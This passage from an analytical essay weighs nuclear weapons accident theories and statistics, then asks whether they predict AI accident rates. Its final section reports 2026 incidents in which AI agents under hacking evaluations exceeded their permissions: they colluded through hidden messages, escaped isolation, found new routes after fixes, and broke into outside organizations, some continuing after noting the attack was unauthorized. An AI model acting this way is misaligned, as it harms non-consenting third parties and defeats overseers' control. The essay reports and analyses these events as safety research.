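Perrow sided with Sagan and credited him with strengthening normal accident theory by adding the limits of human reasoning and the interests of groups. He argued that air traffic control, one of the high reliability school's best examples, became safer after separation rules and narrow routes made it less tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues wrote that the safety of such simple, loosely coupled systems "seems to support Perrow's arguments rather than contradict them".

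A more damaging charge is that normal accident theory cannot be falsified. Perrow gives no rate at which accidents should occur, so a long period without accidents doesn't count against the theory. He also doesn't count most famous disasters, including Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez*, as system accidents, because he thinks people made large, avoidable mistakes in them. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes a footnote in which Perrow admits a "possible circularity" in his chart. He may have judged some systems to be complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew that they had accidents.

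Leveson and colleagues add that Sagan's near misses fit either theory, since a reader can take them as proof of luck or as proof that the defenses held. The number of near misses alone does, but the files could have contradicted some of his other claims. They could have shown that officers reported the 1962 incidents up the chain of command and that commanders changed the procedures, but the files did not show this. Nobody has checked the records in this way for a large sample of nuclear incidents chosen without regard to how alarming they were, so it is hard to know how typical his cases are.

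Sagan also predicted that safety problems would emerge rapidly once new nuclear states deployed assembled weapons, and he called their clean record "the lull before the storm". India and Pakistan have since built substantial forces, and no catastrophic accident is known. India's accidental firing of an unarmed missile into Pakistan in 2022 is the kind of event he had in mind, but one case in more than two decades is weak support for his prediction. Secrecy in both countries makes the prediction hard to assess.

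### Reliable but unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools mistakenly treat accidents as the result of something failing, so they look for ways to make people and parts more dependable, or argue that nobody can. In her terms, a component is reliable if it does what its specification requires and a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses, and neither property implies the other.

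The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, crashed even though every part met its specification. Its landing legs sent a spurious signal as they unfolded, which engineers expected from legs that were working properly. The software was written to treat such a signal as a landing, so it shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

Goldsboro is a close parallel, because more reliable timers and batteries would only have carried bomb 1 through its firing sequence more dependably. Weak links, by contrast, protect a weapon by failing. Leveson and colleagues also reject Perrow's pessimism. They agree that redundancy has limits, but say redundancy is one of the least effective ways to improve safety. Designers can instead remove a hazard, separate parts that need not interact, or add interlocks, often while making the system simpler.

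They are just as critical of the high reliability school. Its researchers selected organizations for their good records, so they could not tell whether the organizations' practices caused those records. The carriers they observed were on peacetime exercises, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. A sailor can safely stop a landing because the aircraft goes around again. La Porte and a co-author also described these organizations as having "nearly full knowledge" of their technology.

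Few of those conditions held for nuclear weapons. Strategic Air Command put deterring war ahead of safety and accepted risk to stay ready. Its crews could not always stop work without consequences, as the men at Damascus found. The engineers also had significant gaps in their knowledge, as Sandia's tests on charred circuits showed.

### Minot, 2007

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, and the next day the bomber flew them to Barksdale in Louisiana. The flight was the sixth of twelve planned trips to move old missiles for disposal. All twelve missiles aboard should have carried training warheads, but nobody knew about the mistake for 36 hours.

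The mistake got past one check after another:

1. Staff had replaced the official electronic tracking system with an informal process. The movement plan listed the correct missiles, but the paperwork that the crew in the bunker used was out of date.
2. That crew had started its inspection when the transport crew arrived early and towed the missiles away without checking them.
3. The munitions control center approved the load without verifying that anyone had inspected it.
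4. The bomber stood overnight for 15 hours without the guards that nuclear weapons require.
5. An officer from the flight crew looked closely at the six missiles under the right wing, which did carry training warheads, and not at the six under the left.
6. The pilot signed for twelve unarmed missiles without a final check.

The aircraft sat at Barksdale for about nine more hours before a member of the unloading team noticed something odd and a skeptical supervisor confirmed it.

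This was not a system accident in Perrow's sense, because nothing interacted in an unexpected way and a day and a half was ample time to catch the mistake. Sagan's account of redundancy explains it better. He writes that nobody checked because "everyone assumed someone else would do it". He also thinks people underrate the danger, because pilots who didn't know they were carrying nuclear weapons would not have followed the procedures for them in an emergency. However, the W80 warheads on these missiles had improved safety features, strong and weak links and insensitive explosive, which made a crash much less likely to spread plutonium than the one at Thule.

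The official findings are closer to high reliability theory. The Air Force's investigation, released in October, blamed an "erosion of adherence to weapons-handling standards" and a limited number of airmen who had ignored procedure. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, reportedly worried that it confined the blame to middle-ranking officers, and he asked retired general Larry Welch to lead a wider review. Welch's panel found that merging nuclear units with conventional ones had left far fewer leaders whose daily work was nuclear weapons, and that the mission had lost standing. In the Berkeley school's terms, leaders had stopped giving the work priority.

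The informal tracking process at Minot also shows the risk of letting front-line staff adapt rules to suit their work, a practice high reliability researchers tend to admire. Leveson objects that such workers often lack the wider information needed to know which rules they can safely bend.

The Air Force did learn from the incident, with help from outside. The first internal report included the line "No press interest anticipated", and the public found out because officials leaked the story to the *Military Times*. The Air Force then relieved four commanders, stripped 65 airmen of their certification, banned storing nuclear and non-nuclear weapons together and, in October 2008, announced a single command for its nuclear bombers and missiles. The wing at Minot improved slowly. It failed an inspection in December 2007, regained its certification in March 2008 and got the lowest possible rating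 for security in May, before passing in August.

In 2006 the Air Force had also mistakenly shipped Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies for nuclear missiles, which contained no nuclear material, and nobody noticed until 2008. Admiral Kirkland Donald investigated and found that the error shared causes with the Minot incident, and in June 2008 Gates asked for the resignations of the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff. Lapses continued elsewhere. According to the National Security Archive, in 2014 anti-nuclear activists easily got through the perimeter of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands, where NATO stores nuclear weapons.

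That January the Air Force also disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. About 90 officers eventually came under suspicion. Most of them could have passed honestly, but commanders had been using the scores to decide promotions, and anything under 100 percent looked like failure. Sagan had described the same habit in his debate with Waltz as goal displacement, in which an organization fixes on a narrow measure and loses sight of its purpose. The tests were meant to reveal what the officers didn't know, and the cheating hid this from their commanders.

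## What zero accidental nuclear explosions can show

Dividing the number of accidental nuclear explosions by the number of accidents gives a risk of zero per accident, which nobody believes. Rowan's *A Perfect Record* describes how hard it is to judge the risk of something that has never happened. A former Air Force chief of staff said the chance of an unauthorized missile launch was as close to zero as anything he could imagine, while former defense secretaries Robert McNamara and William Perry stressed the role of luck. The clean record fits either view, but it limits how high the risk can have been.

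### The highest rate that fits the record

Suppose every accident has the same chance, p, of causing a nuclear explosion, and one accident's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance that a single accident causes no nuclear explosion is 1 − p, and the chance that n accidents all cause none is (1 − p)^n. If p were 50 percent, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion would be as unlikely as 32 coin tosses that all land tails.

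Statisticians usually reject any p that would have given the actual record less than a 5 percent chance. The highest value that survives is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no nuclear explosions in the 32 official accidents, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the chance of one is about 9 percent per accident. For the 16 accidents that could have led to a nuclear explosion, the limit is about 17 percent. Dividing three by the number of accidents gives a good approximation of the limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

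These figures are upper limits, not estimates. If each accident had a 2 percent chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of 32 accidents without one would still have been slightly better than even. The table therefore also gives the rate at which that chance would have been 50 percent.

| What is counted | Number | Rate that makes a clean record an even bet | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
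| Weapons whose high explosive detonated with the core in place, including four at Thule | 7 | 9% | 35% |
| Official accidents that could have led to a nuclear explosion | 16 | 4% | 17% |
| All official accidents | 32 | 2% | 9% |
| The longest private list of accidents | about 66 | 1% | 4% |
| Entries in the military's 1967 compilation | about 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.3% |

The bounds lower in the table look more reassuring but are less informative because their calculation includes bombs without nuclear cores and minor mishaps as successes. The 17 percent bound is therefore fairer than the 9 percent one.

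The American government made this mistake publicly in February 1958, when it cited twelve years without an accidental nuclear explosion and called the risk negligible (The Press, *Report On Dangers Of Nuclear Weapon Mishap*, 1958). Twelve of the accidents on the official list had happened by then. In all but one, the bomb had no core or there was no complete bomb. The exception was a fire in Morocco about two weeks before the statement. With one relevant accident, the upper bound on the probability of a nuclear explosion per accident is 95 percent, so the record supported almost no conclusion about the sealed-pit weapons then entering service.

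### Three million accidents

The Pentagon's 1968 standard allows a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation per accident. By the formula, the upper bound would fall that low only after about three million accidents without a detonation. At the official rate of one accident a year, that would take three million years. Sandia's broader count, which includes about 66 weapons a year in significant accidents and incidents, would reduce this to about 45,000 years.

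A single explosion, however, would have discredited the figure. If the risk were one in a million per accident, the chance of at least one detonation in 16 accidents would be about 16 in a million. The record for nuclear reactors does include failures. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) compared the industry's calculated accident rates with the reactor accidents that had happened and rejected the calculations with very high confidence, even after allowing for safety standards that varied between regions and over time. No weapons accident has caused a nuclear explosion, so the record has not provided a similar test of the designers' figures.

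Support for the one-in-a-million figure therefore has to come from engineering. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* lists testing, modeling, analysis and design features as the main methods. With two independent barriers, each needs to fail no more than once in a thousand accidents. Engineers can support that figure by testing each barrier about 3,000 times without a failure, for a total of 6,000 tests instead of three million.

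Testing the barriers separately doesn't show that they fail independently. If one accident in 100,000 defeats both at once, the true risk is about eleven times the limit. Even if engineers tested the two barriers together 3,000 times under realistic conditions, they would have only a 3 percent chance of seeing that joint failure. They have to rule it out by understanding how the parts behave in a fire or a crash.

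### Starting from a belief

Bayesian statistics offers another way to handle a record with no failures. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible value of p seems, and updates it with the record to get a posterior. *What Are the Odds* (Lundgren 2013) used this approach to assess the odds of nuclear war over 66 years, for which conventional methods have too little data.

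The mathematics is simplest if the prior is a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. After n accidents with no detonation, the average value of p is a / (a + b + n). The uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally plausible, has a = b = 1. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = 0.5 and puts more weight near 0 and 1.

| Prior | Average risk before any accidents | After 16 clean accidents | After 32 |
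|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Confident engineer (a = 1, b = 999,999) | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both standard choices for someone who claims to know nothing, yet after 16 accidents without a nuclear explosion, the uniform prior gives nearly twice the risk that the Jeffreys prior does. With the uniform prior, it takes 32 such accidents to reach the estimate that the Jeffreys prior gives after 16. Both priors start from an average risk of one half, but nobody in 1958 expected half of all accidents to end in a nuclear explosion. The record lowers the engineer's estimate by less than one part in 10,000.

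Los Alamos statisticians Picard and Vander Wiel write in *Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions* that a single precisely defined prior often fails to describe what people know, especially when the prior is meant to be informative. They warn that the results can then look more precise than they are.

A rougher prior may suit nuclear weapons better. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a weapon is sound, with a one-in-a-million risk of a nuclear explosion per accident, or has a hidden flaw that makes the risk 5 percent. After 16 accidents without a nuclear explosion, she should still put the chance of a flaw at 31 percent, and after 32, at 16 percent. This is closer to the question the designers faced, since some weapons of the period had serious faults that testing later revealed.

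The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* describes how some people took the absence of nuclear explosions as evidence that the weapons were safe, while Schlosser thinks the country was lucky. By the same arithmetic, if the risk was one in 50 per accident, the chance of 16 accidents without a nuclear explosion was 72 percent. If the risk was one in a million, that outcome was practically certain. The record therefore favors the lower risk by odds of only 1.4 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. It is strong evidence against a risk of one in five, which would have given less than a 3 percent chance of no explosion.

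### Estimates from the 1950s

RAND studied the problem while the record was still very short. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé 1958) proposed locks and additional sensors that would keep a weapon from firing without the proper conditions. The statistician Albert Madansky worked on the probabilities. According to Chicago Booth's *Albert Madansky Professor Emeritus Obituary*, he used Bayesian methods because there were no earlier accidental detonations to count, and he examined each component of the bomb to see where something could go wrong. Parts of the roughly 200-page report remain redacted.

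An analyst can estimate the probability that a bomb will explode by accident from recorded failures of its components, such as a stuck switch, even though no accidental nuclear explosion has happened. But the analyst has to think of every route to an explosion. A list drawn up in 1958 would have missed charred insulation, a hazard that Sandia's fire tests revealed about a decade later.

Bayesian reasoning also shows why a clean record gave only limited reassurance in 1958. With a uniform prior, after n clean accidents, the chance that the next m will all be clean is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 16 clean accidents, the chance of another 16 is just over one half, and the chance of another 160 is about 10 percent. A clean record therefore gives reassurance only for about as many further accidents as it already contains. The United States was about to add thousands of weapons and put more of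 them in the air.

Much of RAND's concern was about what people might do with the weapons. The blog Isegoria reprints what appears to be Iklé's own recollection that one man with access to a weapon could have set off an unauthorized nuclear detonation. Counting crashes and fires would not give an estimate of that risk.

In 1959 Carl Carlson of Sandia put the risk of a spontaneous nuclear detonation at one in a hundred million. The figure excluded human error, which started many of the accidents in the 1967 compilation. The National Security Archive's summary of the study gives the number without a unit. For an arsenal of 10,000 weapons, the chance of an explosion each year would be 1 in 10,000 if the figure is per weapon per year, but nearly 4 percent if it is per weapon per day.

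Another Sandia study, from 1957, addressed how much risk the public should accept. Its premise, which Hellman explains but does not necessarily share in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, was that accidental detonations should kill no more Americans per year, on average, than natural disasters such as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. For example, if disasters killed 500 people a year and one accidental explosion would kill 500,000, the rule would tolerate one explosion in a thousand years. The rule sets a target but is not evidence that the weapons met it. It also leaves out the possibility that an explosion might start a war.

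### What near misses add

The zero-failure formula gives the same weight to every accident without a nuclear explosion, whether the weapon went through most of its firing sequence, as Bomb 1 did at Goldsboro, or its safety devices were never stressed. An analyst can learn much more from the same accidents by looking at how many barriers remained in each. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* takes this approach to the risk of nuclear use and identifies thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorized detonation. Bennett argues that case studies suit rare events because they can draw on near misses as well as on the event itself.

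The method divides an explosion into steps and estimates the chance of each one. An accident must release or damage the weapon, the early safeguards must fail, and then the last barrier must fail. The early steps happen often enough to be counted. Multiplying the chances gives the risk of the whole sequence, provided each is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened.

At Goldsboro, the breakup of the aircraft released both bombs and pulled out their safing pins. If the rack and the pins failed independently, each once in a thousand accidents, both would fail together once in a million accidents. Both failing for two bombs in one night is strong evidence that this assumption was wrong. So although the crash added one more accident without a nuclear explosion to the record, a careful observer should have concluded that an explosion was more likely than previously thought.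 The officials who put off replacing older weapons in the 1970s reasoned instead from the fact that no explosion had occurred.

Assuming the pins give no protection, the risk of a nuclear explosion in a midair breakup is roughly the chance that the arm/safe switch is at "arm" or that current gets past it. Sandia knew of thirty-odd cases in which such a switch had operated by accident, and Schlosser told Drollette that other switches identical to the one at Goldsboro later proved defective. Estimating a probability from the thirty-odd cases would also require knowing how many times a switch could have failed, and no such count is public.

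| Assumed number of switch exposures | Chance of failure per exposure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003% |

The chance that the one remaining barrier would fail differs by a factor of a thousand depending on the assumption. Even the right total wouldn't be enough, because the analyst also needs to know how long the faults lasted. A switch that moves to "arm" is a danger in a crash only until someone notices and resets it. Most exposures were also ordinary flights and ground handling, in which nothing damaged the wiring. The crash at Yuba City, where a short circuit probably carried current around a newer switch, suggests that the failure rate in a crash was higher, but two bombs are too few to say by how much.

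Some near misses could not be studied. Six of the official accidents ended with a weapon or its core lost, mostly at sea, so nobody could examine the switches and batteries.

### Accidents that were not alike

The formula assumes that accidents are independent and equally dangerous, and neither is true. Bombs in the same crash go through the same breakup and fire, so it is more cautious to count accidents than weapons. The Air Force also modified the remaining Mark 39s after Goldsboro and ended airborne alert after Thule, so later accidents involved somewhat different weapons and operations.

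The 17 percent bound holds for the average risk of the 16 accidents even if some were more dangerous than others. This is because unequal risks never make a record of no nuclear explosions more likely than equal risks with the same average would. But the average can be low even if one accident was very dangerous. If 15 of the accidents had no real chance of causing a nuclear explosion and the sixteenth had a 50 percent chance, the average would be only about 3 percent, and there would still have been a 50 percent chance of no explosion.

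The bound also depends slightly on which accidents are counted. Excluding the bomb that sank in deep water, the submarine *Scorpion* and the fire in Morocco leaves 13 accidents and raises the bound to 21 percent. Adding the Lakenheath fire, which the official list omits, to the original 16 accidents lowers the bound to 16 percent.

The change in weapon design matters more. No accident on the official list involved a weapon with both strong and weak links, which today's weapons are believed to have. The number of relevant accidents for current weapons is therefore zero, and the formula gives an upper bound of 100 percent. Engineers have good reasons to think the true risk is tiny, but those reasons come from laboratory work, not from the accident record.

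Counting years instead of accidents makes the record look longer without adding much evidence. The 76 years from 1950 through 2025 passed without an accidental nuclear explosion, which gives an upper bound of about 4 percent a year. However, 26 of the 32 official accidents happened in the 13 years from 1956 through 1968, and those years alone give a bound of 21 percent a year. Since bombers stopped flying with nuclear weapons on alert, a year without an accidental nuclear explosion has been weak evidence about what would happen if those flights resumed.

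Falling exposure can also keep an accidental explosion from being inevitable, though people often argue that one is bound to happen. Hellman quotes the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought the laws of probability virtually guaranteed such an accident, and Schlosser told Drollette that any risk above zero will eventually produce one. This is true if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero. A constant risk of one in a thousand a year gives a 63 percent chance of an explosion within a thousand years. But if the risk starts at one in a thousand and halves every ten years, the chance over all future time is only about 2 percent.

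Incomplete reporting can make nuclear weapons look either more or less dangerous than they were. Blair (2014), reviewing Schlosser's book, wrote that the full record of nuclear accidents remains hidden. If the known record omits accidents that could have caused a nuclear explosion but didn't, the real number of trials without an explosion is larger, and the 17 percent bound is too high. Omitted near misses make the weapons look safer than they were, because each one is an uncounted barrier failure, as when handlers charged a firing unit by mistake and told no one.

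### Would anyone have been left to ask?

A clean record can also mislead if nobody would have survived a bad one to study it. Suppose any accidental nuclear explosion would have led to a war that killed everyone. Anyone looking back today would then find no such explosions, whether the weapons had been safe or very dangerous, so the record would provide no information about their safety.

The size of this distortion depends on the chance that someone would have survived an explosion to examine the record. If that chance was 90 percent, the upper bound for the 16 accidents rises from 17.1 to 17.6 percent. If it was 50 percent, the bound rises to about 20.5 percent. The record stops being useful evidence only when survival becomes very unlikely.

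The real chance that humanity would have survived an accidental nuclear explosion was probably well above 90 percent. A bomb that exploded in North Carolina or Spain would have left most of the world alive, and even a war that followed might not have killed everyone. Officials at the time planned for the world to continue after an accident. Carlson's 1959 study warned that public and diplomatic reactions to an explosion could force the military to cut back its nuclear forces, which assumes the public would survive. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* considered the political and military consequences of one explosion, including one that an enemy staged to look like an American accident.

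Whether such an explosion would have started a war depended on how leaders reacted. The economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 paper *Meteors, Mischief, and War* argued that wars are caused by decisions rather than accidents. It recommended forces that could survive an attack, so that leaders would not feel they had to launch before they understood what had happened. The danger of war was greatest at Thule, because of the warning radar there. None of the official accidents happened during the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders would have been most inclined to assume the worst.

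Survivorship bias is a more serious problem for estimates of all-out nuclear war, because a large war could leave few people able to study the odds. For accidental explosions, it raises the 17 percent bound by perhaps half a percentage point.

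## Can nuclear accident rates predict AI accident rates?

The accident record sets only loose limits on how dangerous nuclear weapons were, so any AI forecast based on it starts from uncertain numbers. Writers on AI have mostly borrowed Perrow's and Sagan's explanations of why accidents happen instead of using the numbers. These explanations provide little basis for estimating how often accidents happen.

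### Who has made the comparison

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, granted that AI is a very different technology from nuclear weapons, but argued that in operation the two share the features that make accidents normal in Perrow's sense. Many AI systems are opaque even to their builders and can act faster than a person can step in. Companies working to a deadline have reasons to ignore small anomalies, and fear of giving away secrets discourages them from telling competitors about them.

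Maas concluded that AI accidents are inevitable. He also expected operators to learn little from near misses, because it may be unclear what counts as a near miss in an AI system. He saw less risk where people act slowly on an AI system's output, as in criminal sentencing, and more where rivals compete on speed. His conclusion has the same weakness as Perrow's theory, on which it is based. Neither gives a rate, so an inevitable accident could happen next year or next century.

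*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) similarly argued that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder to understand and normal accidents more common. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and co-authors made organizational risk one of four main categories. They drew on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, and thought a catastrophic accident could happen even without malice or competitive pressure.

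More recent work rarely uses weapons accidents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them into four problem areas, none of which is weapons accidents. The closest is domestic safety regulation, where researchers mostly draw on nuclear power, aviation and other civilian industries. Hatz thinks the analogy is useful even though the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings about failed policies and precedents for bold proposals. None of those uses requires nuclear accident rates to predict AI accident rates. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likewise treats nuclear energy as the most direct parallel and sets the arms race aside.

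Two papers come closer to Sagan's concerns. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) cites his book and uses the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters to argue that AI developers are drifting toward failure. Normalization of deviance means gradually accepting departures from safety standards because nothing bad has happened yet. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) looks for organizational habits that were behind past disasters and that AI developers repeat. It treats these habits as hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to a loss but have not yet done so, so it doesn't need an accident count.

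Nuclear accident rates could predict how many AI accidents to expect only if the two fields defined accidents and measured exposure in the same way, and if an accident were about as likely to become a catastrophe in both. Until 2026, the record of AI accidents was too limited to check any of these conditions.

### The AI accidents of 2026

The three best-documented cases all happened while organizations were testing how well AI agents could hack. An agent is an AI model that takes many steps on its own to complete a task. The testers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

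Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An update to OpenAI's first announcement (2026) adds that they used four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI gave three outside investigators limited access on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove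 non-public information from their report. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected the alert to the intrusion the next day.

There had been earlier signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed a shared server. Security staff closed the routes they had found, and testing resumed on July 7. By July 8 the agents had found another route. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders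 handling the July 5 response did not know about the message board or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, another developer, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Staff began on July 23 and by the next day had found three break-ins at real organizations, in six runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, they did. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

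The third case involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Between July 25 and 28, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The most serious attempt failed because a maintainer of a public software project rejected the agent's code. AISI found no resulting harm.

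On September 28, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that others install. On October 1, AISI published an update on the security of its own evaluations, including work still to do.

### What would count as an accident

The AI field has no agreed definition of an incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) called existing definitions inconsistent and unclear. The word also means different things in the nuclear and AI fields. In the Pentagon's older usage, an incident is less serious than an accident. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses "incident" for events that did harm and "hazard" for those that plausibly could. Its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During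 Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classifies that case as an incident because a malfunction directly caused the unauthorized access.

Accidents can also be defined by their cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines an accident as harm from an unintentional failure. It distinguishes accidents from misuse, where people cause harm deliberately, and from misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. This definition would put the July cases in different categories. OpenAI calls its agents' actions misaligned, and some of the agents noted in their recorded reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized before they continued. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure, because its models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. In both companies' cases, agents broke into the systems of outsiders who had not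 consented.

The Pentagon's definition is based on outcomes and includes unauthorized use, so it would cover both. But its clause on hazards to the public, "actual or implied", could also cover almost any security flaw in an AI product. In practice, the Pentagon also seems to have excluded tests. Its list omits the four failed Thor launches of 1962, possibly because they carried test warheads. If tests are excluded, none of the AI cases would count, since all happened during evaluations.

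An accident rate also depends on what counts as one accident. The official list counts a bomber crash with four bombs aboard as one. It's less obvious whether to count the intrusion into Hugging Face as one accident, 700 cases of agent misconduct or several break-ins at different companies. Hatz's review includes a proposal that developers decide in advance which kinds of events they will report, which would help.

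### A run is not a year

The table takes the simplest reading, in which each connected series of actions is one event.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Runs involved | about 700 | 6 | 10 |
| Runs examined or launched | tens of thousands | 141,006 | 122 |
| Share of runs involved | between 0.7% and 7% | 0.004% | 8% |

AISI's share is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but that doesn't mean its agents are 2,000 times as dangerous, because the test conditions differed. AISI gave its agents open internet access and a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Most of Anthropic's runs presumably never encountered the open connection.

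The share also depends on the model. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 percent) involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. The runs weren't independent, because agents found and used accounts and messages that earlier agents had left behind. If they had been independent, nine in 43 would be consistent with a true rate of about 11 to 35 percent.

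Converting a rate per run into a rate per year means multiplying by the number of runs in a year, which the tester chooses. Anthropic had one event for every 47,000 runs. A company that did 47,000 such runs a year would expect one event annually, which matches the official American nuclear rate. With ten times as many runs, it would expect ten. The match results from the choice of 47,000 runs, so it isn't evidence about AI or nuclear weapons.

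The rate also depends on the period chosen, and starting the period at the first known accident makes the rate look higher. Three events in the four months from April through July is a rate of nine a year. Anthropic has run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025, and if its review reached back that far, the rate was about two a year.

Even with the units settled, a test with safeguards off isn't comparable to a year of military operations, because it measures what happens under conditions the testers chose. In the closest nuclear counterpart, the one-point safety experiments in Nevada, 23 of 33 tests gave a measurable nuclear yield. Those experiments showed what certain designs would do once the explosive had gone off at one point, not how often weapons accidents end in a nuclear explosion or how often bombers crash. AISI's 21 percent similarly describes what one model did with open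 internet access, a hard task and its developer's filters off. Estimating a rate for ordinary use would require knowing how often those conditions arise elsewhere, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is in other settings.

Unlike the Nevada tests, which stayed on government land, the AI tests reached outsiders, so they were also real accidents. An accident rate for them would use a year of one organization's testing program as its unit of exposure. That unit is sensible, but the count of accidents would still be incomplete.

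A bomber crash is hard to miss, although the Pentagon left some off its list. The break-ins at Anthropic went unnoticed for up to three months, until another company's disclosure prompted a search. A developer would report zero accidents whether it had searched its records and found none or had never searched them.

### From accident to catastrophe

For nuclear weapons, the worst direct outcome is well defined, and engineers know the steps that lead to it. At Goldsboro, they could list which parts had operated and which one had not. No comparable list exists for AI. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a good score on a test. People disagree about whether similar behavior could lead to mass deaths, and by what steps, so the chance that an AI accident becomes a catastrophe has no agreed meaning.

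The zero-failure formula still gives an upper bound, but not a very helpful one. For the same record, the bound is 45 percent per event if we count five events without a catastrophe, and 0.4 percent per run if we count the roughly 716 runs involved.

Counting the barriers that remained is more useful. AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. The project maintainer who refused the code was a little like the arm/safe switch at Goldsboro, but he kept an agent from tampering with one piece of software, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

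According to The Decoder, METR has said that an independent investigation should establish, among other things, whether agents took active steps to deceive people, whether they colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering the last question would come closest to supplying the missing probability. Each investigation could take weeks or months.

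One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last. Maas had warned in 2018 that there might not be many such warnings. The cases of 2026 partly support him. People saw early signs at OpenAI, but those leading the response did not understand them until after the break-in.

### Why the AI risk could be higher or lower

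A nuclear weapon doesn't try to get around its safety devices. At Yuba City, a short circuit probably carried current past an improved switch by accident. OpenAI's agents were looking for a way out, and they found a new one within days of the fix. They concentrated their efforts on the hardest tasks. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Engineers multiply the failure rates of independent barriers to show that a weapon is safe. That calculation is much weaker evidence of safety when the system looks for gaps, and weaker still when agents tell one another where the gaps are.

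Copying AI models also makes the prediction harder. A design fault affects every warhead of its type, as the Navy found with the W47, but the warheads don't fail together unless something happens to all of them. An AI developer can launch thousands of agents from one model in a day, all with the same flaw.

AI models also change faster than nuclear weapons did. The accident record for sealed-pit weapons without strong and weak links is little help in estimating the accident rate of weapons that have them, but those devices took decades to spread through the arsenal. AI developers replace their leading models every few months. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often in AISI's simulations than earlier OpenAI models did, so a rate measured on one of those models would have underestimated Astra's.

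Anthropic's cases give some reason to think the trend may run the other way. The oldest of its three models continued after recognizing that it had reached a real system, while the newest stopped on its own. Anthropic cautions that three cases are not a controlled comparison. The two findings also concern different companies' models and different tests, so together they don't establish a trend in either direction.

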